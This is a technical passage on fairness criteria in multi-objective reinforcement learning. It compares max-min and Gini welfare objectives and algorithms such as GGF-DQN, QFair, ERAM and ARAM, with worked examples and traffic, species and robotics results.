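The total return also gives a lower bound on Gini welfare, which is at least the smallest weight times the total. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "welfare floor" and uses it to argue that a policy trained on the total is a good starting point. With 16 objectives and each weight half the one before, the floor is only 1/65,535 of the total, and for max-min it is zero. The bound also fails for negative returns, such as those of the traffic light. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, returns of (−4,−1) have a Gini welfare of −3, below the floor of −1.67.

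The **per-step minimum** is a lower bound on both criteria, and it is exact when the same objective has the lowest reward at every step. It makes sense when, for example, two species must both survive every year. It is useless when each step rewards only one objective, as when an agent collects items one at a time.

A **soft minimum** replaces the minimum with a smooth function, which suits training by gradients:

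softmin(v) = −τ log(e^(−v_1/τ) + ... + e^(−v_K/τ))

The soft minimum with temperature τ lies below the true minimum of K returns by at most τ log K. It approximates the minimum closely when τ is small and behaves more like an average as τ grows. For example, it prefers (3,3) to (2,6) only if τ is below about 1.64. Because τ has the same units as the returns, a value chosen for γ = 0.9 is effectively ten times smaller at γ = 0.99. Smoothing also doesn't turn the objective into a sum over steps, and the designer still has to choose whether to apply it to expected returns or to each run.

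Park and colleagues instead soften the choice of actions by adding a bonus for randomness. In the running example, the bonus breaks the tie in favour of mixing a1 and a2 evenly. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* that the loss from such a bonus is at most β log|A| / (1 − γ), where β is the size of the bonus and |A| is the number of actions. With β = 0.1, the loss could be up to 1.1 from the optimum of 15. The actual loss is about 0.02, because the agent takes a3 in only 0.3% of steps.

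Maximising the total with a **floor for each objective** guarantees the floor if any policy can meet it, but gives the agent no incentive to exceed it. If a2 gave rewards of (0, 3.1) instead of (0, 3), a floor of 5 would lead to expected returns of 5 and 25.8, while max-min would give both objectives 15.2. The highest floor that some policy can meet is the max-min optimum, so a designer could find it by raising the floor and retraining until no policy succeeds. Floors work best when the threshold has a meaning of its own. Park, Nam and colleagues combine the two approaches in a traffic controller that applies max-min to waiting times and a separate limit to greenhouse gas emissions. A floor on expected returns does not guarantee anything about single runs. Floors are also no easier to encode in one reward, since Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for them.

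The **expected minimum** is a lower bound on the minimum of expected returns, and Park, Nam and colleagues criticise earlier max-min methods for maximising it instead. Fan and colleagues note that it is computationally harder than the minimum of expected returns, so it would be an odd choice as a shortcut. It can also be too cautious for a designer who wants only fairness on average, as in the example by Roijers and colleagues, where maximising it leads to the safe action.

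### The GGF-DQN update, line by line

Another common substitute is harder to recognise, because it looks like ordinary value learning with a welfare function inserted. DQN, short for deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected future return from taking action a in state s and then continuing with the best-looking actions. In GGF-DQN, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer replace this number with a vector that has one entry per objective. When the agent moves from s to s' and receives the reward vector r, training moves Q(s, a) towards

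r + γ Q(s', a*), where a* maximises GGF(r + γ Q(s', a')) over the next actions a'.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer want to maximise the Gini welfare of the expected returns. They acknowledge that the action a* should ideally depend on an average over all possible next states, which is hard to compute. They conclude that GGF-DQN instead maximises expected welfare, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on the intended objective.

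The update is more mixed than that:

1. Q(s', a') already averages over everything that may happen after s'. The welfare function therefore applies to an average future, as it would in the welfare of expected returns.
2. The rule picks a* separately for each next state. This average lies outside the welfare function, as it would in expected welfare.
3. The network then averages the resulting vectors over next states. When the agent later chooses an action in s, it applies the welfare function to that average, so the average is now inside.
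4. The rule counts the latest reward when it picks a*, but none of the earlier ones. When the agent actually acts in s', it ignores the latest reward too.

The rule therefore matches neither criterion exactly. Two examples show how far it can differ from each. Both use min-DQN, which replaces Gini welfare with the minimum. Park and colleagues tested this version and describe it as maximising the expected minimum.

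In the example by Roijers and colleagues, the risky action leads to discounted future returns of either (27, 0) or (0, 27), and the safe one to (9, 9). The network averages the two risky outcomes to (13.5, 13.5). Min-DQN then compares 13.5 with 9 and takes the risky action, which has the higher minimum of expected returns but an expected minimum of 0.

In the running example, it can fail on both criteria. After a1 gives rewards of (3,0), the best next action is a2, and after a2 it is a1. The estimates therefore settle on the returns of strict alternation, which are (15.8, 14.2) starting with a1 and (14.2, 15.8) starting with a2. Starting with a3 gives a lower minimum, 13.8. But there is only one state, so the agent compares the same three vectors at every step. If it breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, it takes a1 forever, and its actual minimum is 0 rather than the estimated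 14.2.

The same problem occurs without a tie. If a2 gives rewards of (0, 3.1), the estimated minimum is 14.7 for a1 and 14.2 for a2, so the agent always takes a1. Jensen's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it compares two scores of the same policy, and these estimates are for a policy the agent does not follow.

Real problems are often easier, because the state reflects some of what happened earlier. When a traffic light gives a road too little green time, the queue there grows, and the agent can see the queue. This may partly explain why GGF-DQN had higher Gini scores than ordinary DQN in the species and traffic tests. GGF-DQN did well on the species problem, but in traffic the Gini version of PPO, which adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly, scored higher. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer suggest that the traffic problem needs random policies, which DQN does not learn.

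### The Four-Room test

In 2024, Park and colleagues compared min-DQN with their own direct method and with an ordinary DQN trained on the average reward. One test was Four-Room, a small maze in which the agent has limited time to collect items. They placed one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another. Collecting an item gives a reward of 1 on the objective for its type.

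| Method | Type 1 (at most 1) | Type 2 (at most 3) | Smaller average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct max-min method | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.96 |
| Average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Min-DQN | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Min-DQN was worse on both objectives than a method that ignores fairness. Park and colleagues attribute this to the network's starting values. If all estimates begin at zero, the smaller of the two stays at zero until the agent has found both types of item in one run, which rarely happens early in training. They say that the estimates don't change until then, but their formula for the training loss suggests that collecting one item does change that item's entry in the vector while leaving the minimum at zero, so the agent still has no basis for preferring one action to another.

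Better starting values would probably not have been enough. There is only one item of type 1, so once the agent has collected it, the smaller future return is zero whatever the agent does. Min-DQN ignores past rewards when it acts, so it then has no incentive to look for the other items. This would help explain why it found only 0.60 of the three type 2 items on average.

The comparison used the minimum of expected returns, the direct method's own criterion, but the ranking would be the same for the expected minimum. If the averages are item counts, the direct method missed the type 1 item in 4% of runs and found no type 2 item in at most another 4%, so its expected minimum was at least 0.92. The same calculation gives at least 0.61 for the average-reward method, while min-DQN's expected minimum cannot exceed 0.60.

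Min-DQN did better in the other two tests. At the simulated crossing, its worst-served road had an expected return of −1837, better than with the average reward but worse than with the direct method. In species conservation, the returns were (22,29) for min-DQN, (4,87) for the average reward and (27,38) for the direct method. In both problems, every objective receives a reward at almost every step, so the minimum is informative from the start. Min-DQN can be a reasonable substitute when rewards are frequent, but the Four-Room results show that adding a minimum to DQN can work less well than leaving DQN unchanged.

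The direct method also involves approximations. In their later paper, Park, Nam and colleagues list it among the methods whose gradient estimates may be inexact.

### QFair and the memory of past rewards

In August 2026, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* introduced QFair, which tries to make an existing policy fairer without retraining it. The existing policy, called the base policy, has learned to maximise the sum of all rewards. QFair changes its action probabilities while it runs:

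π'(a | s, R) is proportional to π(a | s) · exp(λ Q(s, R, a))

Here π is the base policy, R is the vector of rewards collected so far, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Q comes from a separate network, the critic, which estimates how much welfare the rest of the run will add if the agent takes action a and then follows π.

The critic learns from a reward equal to the increase in welfare at each step, φ(R + r) − φ(R), where φ is the welfare function, R is the vector of reward totals so far and r is the vector of rewards from the current step. If φ is the minimum and the rewards are (3,0) and then (0,3), the increases are 0 and 3, which add up to the minimum of the final totals, 3. In general, the intermediate terms cancel and only the final welfare remains. This is a sound way to turn the welfare of a run into a sum, provided the state includes R.

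But the average of that sum over runs is the expected welfare. The paper sets out to maximise the welfare of expected returns, which can differ from expected welfare, as the single coin toss in the running example shows. Its theorem wrongly treats the two as equivalent. The experiments average the returns before applying the welfare function, so they evaluate QFair on the welfare of expected returns, although it trains for expected welfare.

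A further substitution limits how far QFair can change a policy. The critic's scores are calculated as if the base policy takes over again after the next action, and the derivation uses the states that the base policy visits. The formula is therefore optimal only for an approximation that holds close to the base policy. If the base policy never goes near a certain crop, a step towards that crop adds little to the score, because the calculation has the agent turn back afterwards. The experiments also rescale the critic's scores to the same spread in every state, so a trivial difference in welfare can shift the action probabilities as much as a large one.

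In species conservation, which has two objectives, the corrected policies had the largest minimum populations and were more balanced than both the base policies and those trained with Gini weights. The two harder tests were a farm with four crops that regrow at different speeds and a version of Four-Room with three types of item. The table shows the average return of the worst-served objective.

| Test and algorithm | Base policy | With QFair | Trained with Gini weights |
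|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, PPO | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| Crops, A2C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Crops, DQN | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Four-Room, PPO | 0.03 | 0.22 | 57.05 |
| Four-Room, A2C | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.79 |
| Four-Room, DQN | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

QFair made the returns more even, as measured by the coefficient of variation, in all six cases. On the crops it also raised the total, for example from 700 to 804 with PPO. But the worst-served crop still got almost nothing, so max-min fairness hardly improved. Retraining with Gini weights helped the worst-served objective a great deal with PPO, but only slightly or not at all with A2C and DQN. So a better-matched objective does not guarantee that training will succeed. These results come from five training runs for the crops and ten for Four-Room.

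The paper justifies the critic's memory with a proposition that the policy with the highest welfare generally depends on past rewards. In its example, an agent arrives in the same state with accumulated rewards of either (10,2) or (2,10), and its last action adds (1,0) or (0,1). The agent should help whichever objective is behind, but it can't tell which one that is from the state alone. The proposition seems to contradict the lemma of Siddique, Weng and Zimmer that some stationary policy is always optimal.

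The two results concern different criteria. Suppose that both histories are equally likely. An agent that remembers them ends with (10,3) or (3,10), while an agent without memory can choose its last action by tossing a fair coin. Either agent has expected returns of (6.5, 6.5), so memory doesn't improve the minimum of expected returns or their Gini welfare. It does raise the expected minimum from 2.5 to 3.

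The lemma holds because a stationary policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy. The proposition holds for expected welfare, the criterion that QFair's critic learns.

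## Maximising the minimum of expected returns

An agent that maximises the minimum of expected returns can ignore its past rewards, because expected returns depend only on the occupancy measure. If the designer knows the rewards and transition probabilities of a small environment, standard software can find the best policy exactly. For larger or unknown environments, learning algorithms based on the same mathematics adjust the objectives' weights during training.

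### A linear programme

Let d(s, a) be the occupancy measure's entry for action a in state s. Every expected return is a linear function of these entries. However, not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals:

Σ_a d(s', a) = μ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s'

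Here μ(s') is the probability that a run starts in s', and P(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s' after action a. The minimum is not linear, but one extra variable c takes care of that. The programme maximises c subject to the visit equations, d ≥ 0, and

Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r^k(s, a) ≥ c for every objective k.

At the optimum, c equals the lowest expected return, since otherwise c could be higher.

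The running example has one state, so with γ = 0.9 the visit equation is d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 10. The other constraints are 3d_1 + d_3 ≥ c and 3d_2 + d_3 ≥ c. Adding these two and applying the visit equation gives 30 − d_3 ≥ 2c, so c is at most 15, and it reaches 15 only when d_3 = 0 and d_1 = d_2 = 5.

To get a policy from d, the designer divides each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_{a'} d(s, a')

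In the example, this means tossing a fair coin between a1 and a2 at every step. The same division shows why a stationary policy always suffices. Let d be the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses memory. Applying the division to d gives a stationary policy that takes the actions in each state in the same proportions, so d also satisfies the visit equations for that policy. With γ below 1 and fixed action probabilities, those equations have only one solution, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and expected returns. For example, strict alternation has d = (5.26, 4.74, 0), so a stationary policy that takes a1 with probability 0.526 has the same expected returns, (15.8, 14.2).

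The best policy may have to randomise, but it never needs to do so in more than K − 1 states, where K is the number of rewards. A linear programme with an optimum has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Here, this means that some optimal policy uses one action per state plus at most K − 1 extra actions in total. A traffic light with four objectives, for example, needs to randomise in at most three states.

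### Choosing weights instead of a policy

Every linear programme has a "dual", a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a search for weights. A weighted average of the returns is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest return, so the minimum can be written as

min_k J_k = min_w Σ_k w_k J_k,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Max-min then means choosing the policy that does best against the least favourable weights. Park and colleagues use the dual to reverse the order of the two choices:

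max_π min_w Σ_k w_k J_k(π) = min_w V*(w), where V*(w) = max_π Σ_k w_k J_k(π)

V*(w) is the best achievable weighted return at weights w. The right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, because on the right the policy can depend on the weights. The two sides are equal because the achievable vectors of expected returns form a convex set, since any mix of two occupancy measures is another occupancy measure.

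For fixed weights, ordinary reinforcement learning can find V*(w). The weights are the same in every state, so the agent has no reason to change its plan partway through a run. V*(w) is convex because it is the maximum of linear functions of w, one for each policy, so a downhill search over w can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

V*(w) is also an upper bound on the minimum that any policy can achieve. If a designer has a policy with a minimum of 14 and has found weights with V*(w) = 15.5, no other policy can raise the minimum by more than 1.5.

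In the running example, V*(w) is lowest at w = (½, ½), where it equals the optimum of 15, but "always a1" is also optimal for these weights. Taking a1 or a2 and then acting optimally gives a weighted return of 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15, while starting with a3 gives 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. A greedy agent that breaks the tie in favour of a1 takes a1 at every step, so its minimum expected return is 0 even though the weights are correct.

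Park and colleagues call this problem indeterminacy. It arises whenever the best policy has to randomise, because no single reward makes a random mix better than every action in it.

### Breaking ties with entropy

Their remedy is to reward randomness. The entropy of the agent's choice in a state, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log|A| if all |A| actions are equally likely. The new objective is the minimum of expected returns plus β times the total discounted entropy. For given weights, there is now exactly one best policy:

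π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here Q(s, a) is the weighted return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, including future bonuses. In the running example, with equal weights and a small β, this restores the nearly even mix of a1 and a2.

The proof by Park, Nam and colleagues that the bonus costs at most β log|A| / (1 − γ) is short. Let M be a policy's lowest expected return and H its total discounted entropy. Let π* be the best policy without the bonus and π_β the best policy with it. Since π_β maximises M + βH,

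M(π_β) + βH(π_β) ≥ M(π*) + βH(π*).

Rearranging gives M(π*) − M(π_β) ≤ β[H(π_β) − H(π*)]. The entropy at each step is between 0 and log|A|, so the difference in brackets is at most log|A| / (1 − γ).

The bound may suggest that β should be as small as possible. But a small β makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the weights, as the minimum of expected returns in the running example shows:

| β | Weights (0.50, 0.50) | Weights (0.51, 0.49) |
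|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

With β = 0.01, an error of one percentage point in the weights reduces the minimum expected return almost to zero. Learned weights are never exact, so in practice β has to be large enough that their errors have little effect on the minimum.

### A game between a policy and an adversary

Training can be seen as a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent improves its policy for the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight towards the objectives with the lowest returns. In the simplest version, the adversary subtracts a small multiple ℓ of each objective's expected return from that objective's weight, then applies the smallest correction that makes the weights non-negative and add up to 1.

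Suppose that β = 0.1, ℓ = 0.001 and the weights are (0.51, 0.49). The agent's best policy takes a1 about 64% of the time and has expected returns of (19.3, 10.6). Subtracting a thousandth of each return from the corresponding weight gives (0.491, 0.479), and adding 0.015 to both gives (0.506, 0.494). Each round roughly halves the remaining error, so the weights soon approach (½, ½).

With β = 0.01 and the same ℓ, the adversary overshoots. The weights eventually jump between about (0.507, 0.493) and (0.493, 0.507), and the agent switches between a policy that takes a1 almost all the time and one that takes a2 almost all the time. Each policy has a minimum of only about 0.4. The two objectives do equally well when averaged over many rounds, but a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a very unfair one. Theorists therefore distinguish average-iterate convergence, where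 only the average over rounds approaches the solution, from last-iterate convergence, where the latest policy approaches it. Making ℓ smaller over time prevents the jumping in this example.

### The 2024 algorithm: estimating the slope

To improve the weights, an algorithm needs the slope of V*(w), which shows how the best weighted return changes with each weight. Park and colleagues had no formula for this slope, because changing the weights also changes the best policy. Their algorithm estimates it in five steps:

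1. Make 20 copies of the network that estimates Q, and give each copy slightly different weights by adding random noise.
2. Train every copy for one step on the same recorded data.
3. Estimate V* from each copy, and fit a linear function of the weights to the results.
4. Move the weights in the direction in which the fitted function falls, and discard the copies.
5. Train the main network with the new weights, and repeat.

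In theory, as the number of copies grows, the fitted slope approaches the slope of a smoothed version of V*. But this requires an exact value of V* for every copy, which one training step doesn't provide.

In the traffic test described earlier, this method gave the worst-served road an expected return of −1455, ahead of both min-DQN and training on the average reward. To check that the learned weights mattered, Park and colleagues repeated the training with equal weights, changing nothing else. The gap between the north–south and east–west returns widened, much as it had for the agent trained on the average reward. The gap also widened when they used fewer copies, and they recommend about 20.

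The figure of −1455 somewhat overstates how well the worst-off road does. It comes from averaging each road's return over five separately trained policies and then taking the minimum. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, took the minimum for each policy first and then averaged, which gave −1681. The two figures differ for the same reason that the minimum of expected returns differs from the expected minimum, except that here the average is over trained policies instead of runs. The second figure is more relevant because a city would install only one of the five policies.

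### ERAM and ARAM: a smoother adversary

Byeon and colleagues replaced the 20 copies with a formula. In their algorithm ERAM, short for "entropy-regularized adversary for max-min", the agent learns with PPO, a standard method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The adversary's update, in a slightly rearranged form, is

new w_k is proportional to (w_k · exp(−λJ_k))^m, with m = 1/(1 + λτ).

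The exponential shifts weight to objectives with low returns, and λ sets how fast. The power m is less than 1, so it moves the weights back towards equality. For example, suppose the returns are (21, 9), the weights are equal, λ = 0.05 and τ = 5, so that m = 0.8. The exponential makes the second weight 1.82 times the first, and the power reduces this ratio to 1.62. The new weights are (0.38, 0.62). With these weights, a1 gives a weighted reward of 1.15 per step and a2 gives 1.85, so the agent moves towards a2.

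An entropy bonus for the adversary, with strength τ, pulls the weights towards equality. When the adversary uses its best weights, the agent maximises the soft minimum of expected returns at temperature τ, plus its own entropy bonus. Byeon and colleagues criticise earlier methods for optimising substitutes for the minimum. ERAM also optimises a substitute, but its advantage is that the soft minimum stays close to the true minimum if τ is small.

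Byeon and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for ERAM in small environments, where the policy is a table of probabilities. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step if the policy changes faster than the weights. However, the theorem requires a very large τ. In the running example with β = 0.1, τ must be at least 23 million, although no return exceeds 30. The adversary would then keep the weights almost exactly equal whatever the agent did. No choice of β avoids this, because the required τ is always more than 60 times the largest possible return. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ERAM approaches the max-min optimum.

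The experiments are more encouraging. Byeon and colleagues set τ to 0.05 and tested 150 randomly generated environments, 50 each with two, three and four states. The distance between the ceiling V*(w) and the policy's lowest expected return fell quickly at all three sizes.

They also introduced ARAM, which pulls the weights towards a moving reference instead of towards equality. The reference gives more weight to objectives whose rewards have a high average product with the rewards of the worst-off objective. This works as intended when rewards are negative. If every step gives rewards of (−1, −5), the products are 5 and 25, so nearly all the reference weight goes to the worse-off second objective. But if every step gives (5, 1), the products are 5 and 1, and the reference gives 98% of the weight to the better-off objective. The factor exp(−λJ_k) works against this, but a designer using positive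 rewards should check the learned weights. ARAM also has no convergence proof.

The table shows the minimum return in three traffic tests, calculated for each trained policy and then averaged over five policies.

| Method | 4 roads, busy north and south | 4 roads, uneven flow and turns | 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| 2024 method | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
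| PPO on the current worst objective | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| Min-DQN | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| DQN on the average reward | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

ARAM did best in all three tests, and every fairness method beat the average-reward baseline. But min-DQN, which optimises a substitute objective, clearly beat the 2024 method in two of the tests. The frequent rewards that help min-DQN in traffic may matter more here than optimising the exact objective.

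ARAM and ERAM also needed careful tuning. For each test, Byeon and colleagues chose the best of 63 combinations of two adversary settings. In the first test, ERAM's minimum fell to around −6000 with the worst combinations, while ARAM's stayed above roughly −1800. The order of the two methods in the second test is uncertain, because ERAM is slightly ahead of ARAM if we average the returns over the five policies before taking the minimum.

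Outside traffic, ARAM's lead was often smaller. In species conservation, its minimum was 31, while ERAM, the 2024 method and PPO on the worst objective each scored 27. In a test with a robot arm and four targets, all methods scored between 22.4 and 25.3. The reduction in computation was clearer. In the first traffic test, ERAM trained in 111 minutes, compared with 346 for the 2024 method, and used about 5% as many network parameters for each weight update.

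### Exact slopes and hard limits

Park, Nam and colleagues later found that, with the entropy bonus, the slope of V*(w) with respect to w_k is J_k, the expected return of objective k under the best policy for the current weights. The slope therefore doesn't have to be estimated by trial. Changing the weights slightly also changes the best policy, but that change in policy has no first-order effect on V*, because the policy was already the best one. The simple update in the game above therefore follows the exact slope if the agent has found the best policy. In large environments, a network estimates the returns.

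The same approach can handle limits on other quantities, such as power consumption. Each limit has its own multiplier, which starts at zero or above and rises while the policy breaks the limit. The agent maximises the sum of the weighted rewards and each limited quantity times its multiplier, with costs counted as negative. Unlike the weights, the multipliers do not have to add up to 1, so the penalty can grow until the policy meets the limit.

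Park, Nam and colleagues prove that the weights and multipliers converge at a constant rate, up to an error that depends on how accurately the agent estimates Q. The proof assumes that, in at least one state, the available actions affect all the objectives and limited quantities in sufficiently different ways. This can hold only if there are more actions than objectives and limits combined, although they describe exceptions as degenerate. Their traffic test does not meet the assumption, since it has 4 actions, 16 objectives and 1 limit. For cases where the assumption fails, they prove a weaker result about the average of the weights over all rounds.

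In small random environments with limits, they compared the learned value with the exact optimum from the linear programme. The average error was 0.004 for the full method, 0.325 without the limits, 0.657 with fixed equal weights and 1.008 with neither limits nor learned weights. Both parts are necessary, as expected, since the other versions solve different problems. The error varied with β as the running example suggests, falling from 0.061 at β = 0.1 to 0.004 at 0.03, then rising to 0.021 at 0.001.

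They then ran three larger tests:

- In a building with 23 temperature zones, the objectives are comfort on the lower, middle and upper floors, with a limit of 180 on power use.
- In a locomotion task, a simulated robot tries to move quickly in two directions, one of which has extra friction, with a limit of 50 on energy.
- At a crossing with 16 lanes, each lane's waiting time is an objective, with a limit of 70,000 on carbon dioxide emissions.

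Each cell shows the cost, then the minimum return, averaged over five training runs. Bold marks methods that kept within the limit.

| Method | Building (limit 180) | Locomotion (limit 50) | Traffic (limit 70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 227.8; 433.9 | 146.5; 48.2 | 82,698; −27,523 |
| Average reward | 203.7; 641.5 | 275.3; 98.8 | 77,757; −20,434 |
| Average reward with limit | **171.4; 620.9** | **47.8; 83.0** | **67,887; −27,830** |
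| Max-min with limit | **178.7; 639.8** | **28.3; 92.2** | **69,147; −25,229** |
| 2024 max-min method | 202.1; 653.6 | 111.7; 92.7 | 73,162; −21,527 |
| ARAM | 276.9; 664.3 | 620.7; 101.3 | 88,748; −19,700 |

ARAM had the highest minimum in all three tests, but it also had the highest cost. In locomotion, it used more than 12 times the permitted energy. ARAM can't take limits into account, so its high costs don't make it a worse max-min method, but they do make it unsuitable where the limits matter. Of the two methods that met the limits, the max-min version had the higher minimum in every test. Its minimum was 3% higher in the building and 11% higher in locomotion, and in traffic it cut the worst lane's waiting time by 9%.

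The results also suggest that training fell short of the optimum. When Park, Nam and colleagues tightened the locomotion limit from 50 to 40, the minimum rose from 92.2 to 92.9. A stricter limit can't improve the best achievable result, so the first policy must have been suboptimal. The 2024 method also had a lower minimum than the average-reward agent in both locomotion and traffic, even though it was the only one of the two trained to raise the minimum.

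In the building, learning the weights raised the minimum from 626.7 to 639.8. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered the minimum to 563.6 and raised power use to 269.8, well over the limit. All these limits apply to average costs, so a single run can exceed them. Park, Nam and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of an excessive cost as future work.

### Gini welfare as a weaker adversary

Generalized Gini welfare can be handled the same way, with a smaller set of allowed weights. It is the lowest weighted sum over all assignments of the Gini weights to the objectives, so the adversary may choose only these assignments and mixtures of them. With two objectives and Gini weights of ⅔ and ⅓, each objective's weight must stay between ⅓ and ⅔, and the best Gini welfare is the lowest V*(w) in that range.

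In the earlier example, one action pays (0.01, 100) and another pays (1, 1). A max-min adversary raises the first objective's weight to about 0.99, above which the agent prefers the second action. A Gini adversary can raise it only to ⅔, where the first action is still worth 33 per step and the second is worth 1, so the agent always takes the first action. With equal Gini weights, the adversary cannot change the objectives' weights.

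Gini welfare can also be maximised by adjusting the policy directly. Let θ be the policy's parameters. Combining the sorting-free formula that Siddique, Weng and Zimmer use for Gini welfare with the standard policy gradient gives

∇_θ GGF(J) = E[ Σ_k w_ρ(k) A_k(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here ρ(k) is the rank of objective k's expected return, with 1 for the lowest. The advantage A_k(s, a) measures how much better action a is for objective k than the policy's average choice in state s. The expectation is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes, with discounting. In practice, the designer estimates the expected returns, ranks them, and uses the weighted advantage in an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

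For example, an agent that takes a1 70% of the time and a2 otherwise has expected returns of (21, 9), so the second objective gets the weight ⅔. The weighted reward is 1 for a1, 2 for a2 and 1.3 on average. The advantages are −0.3 for a1 and +0.7 for a2, so the update makes a2 more likely.

The ranking has to use expected returns, estimated over many runs. Ranking the returns of each run separately would train the agent for expected welfare instead. The formula also fails when two expected returns are equal, because the weights swap there and the gradient jumps. Since the best policy often makes expected returns equal, the policy tends to hover around that point during training. With all the weight on the lowest expected return, this method is the one listed as "PPO on the current worst objective" in the traffic table. Byeon and colleagues note that switching all the weight between objectives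 guarantees only average-iterate convergence.

### Many overlapping groups

When objectives stand for groups of people, there can be too many to list. Treating people fairly by race and by gender separately doesn't ensure fairness to every combination of the two, and ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a similar game, in which a "regulator" plays the adversary. Each state belongs to one or more groups, and any reward in that state goes to all of them.

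The regulator needs only a procedure for finding the worst-served group, not a list of all the groups. In small environments, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a thousand groups are not much harder to handle than a hundred. Eaton and colleagues prove a similar result for large environments, which holds if the groups are combinations of attributes and an ordinary algorithm can find the best policy for any single reward. They also give a simpler algorithm, FairFictRL, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It is certain to converge, but may do so very slowly.

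One test of FairFictRL used a small network where the agent moves between nodes and earns more at well-connected ones. The best policy for total reward goes to a well-connected node and stays there, earning up to 0.3 per step. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, all groups reached the floor within a few rounds. Raising the floor further reduced the total until all groups earned the same. The test had only three groups, which did not overlap, so it doesn't show how well the method works with thousands of intersecting groups.

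The test also shows a difficulty with small groups. One group contained a single node, which the agent had to visit far more often than any other. Each group's reward is a total, so a group with one member counts as much as a group with hundreds. With many intersections, some groups will be tiny, and a group that the agent can never reach would keep the minimum at zero under every policy. A designer may need to divide by group size and leave out empty groups.

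The algorithm returns a set of policies with a probability for each, and the guarantee covers only their average. In the running example, the set could be "always a1" and "always a2" with equal probability. Choosing one at random and keeping it leaves one objective with nothing. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for falling below the floor, even when another policy's surplus would make up for it. This protects against policies whose expected returns are too low, but a policy that meets the floor in expectation can still fall below it in a single run.

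A designer can also average the policies' occupancy measures and convert the result into one stationary policy with the formula from the linear programme. In a large environment, the designer can approximate this by recording runs of all the policies and training a network to predict the action from the state, with step t weighted by γ^t. The expected returns stay the same if the prediction is accurate, but the agent now randomises at every step. In the running example, this raises the expected minimum from 0 to 12.2.

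## Maximising the expected minimum

An agent that maximises the expected minimum usually has to keep track of its total for each reward during a run. This changes the form of the best policy and the amount of computation needed to find it.

### Why the agent needs a memory

Suppose the running example lasts only two steps, without discounting. A stationary policy takes a1, a2 and a3 with the same probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3 at both steps. The run ends with (3,3) if the agent takes a1 and a2 in either order, and with (2,2) if it takes a3 twice. Combining a3 with one of the others gives a minimum of 1, and repeating a1 or a2 gives 0. The expected minimum is therefore

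6p_1 p_2 + 2p_3 (p_1 + p_2) + 2p_3².

An agent without memory can get at most 2, by always taking a3. Tossing a fair coin between a1 and a2 at each step gives only 1.5. But an agent that remembers its first reward can take a1 and then a2, which gives 3.

The agent needs only a clock here, because nothing in this environment is random and it can follow a fixed list of actions without looking at its rewards. In a random environment, a fixed list can fail. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4,4). An agent without that memory picks the same reward again half the time, so its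 expected minimum is 2.

The loss can be larger with more objectives. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to every user except one. An agent that remembers who received the first reward can leave that user out, so everyone ends with 1. A memoryless agent has to guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 1/n. A wrong guess leaves one user with nothing, so the expected minimum is 1/n.

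Mertens and colleagues write that, under both criteria, a non-linear score requires the state to include accumulated reward. For the minimum of expected returns, this is true only if the agent isn't allowed to randomise, because otherwise some stationary policy is always optimal. For the expected minimum, randomising doesn't remove this requirement. In Vamplew and Foale's example, every policy without memory scores 2, even if it randomises.

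### Solving the problem backwards

Working backwards is possible again once the state includes the totals so far. In the two-step example, the agent has collected (3,0), (0,3) or (1,1) after the first step. The table shows the final totals for each possible second action.

| Collected so far | Then a1 | Then a2 | Then a3 | Best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | (6,0) | (3,3) | (4,1) | 3, with a2 |
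| (0,3) | (3,3) | (0,6) | (1,4) | 3, with a1 |
| (1,1) | (4,1) | (1,4) | (2,2) | 2, with a3 |

The first action is therefore worth 3 if it is a1 or a2, and 2 if it is a3. The agent should start with a1 or a2 and then take the other.

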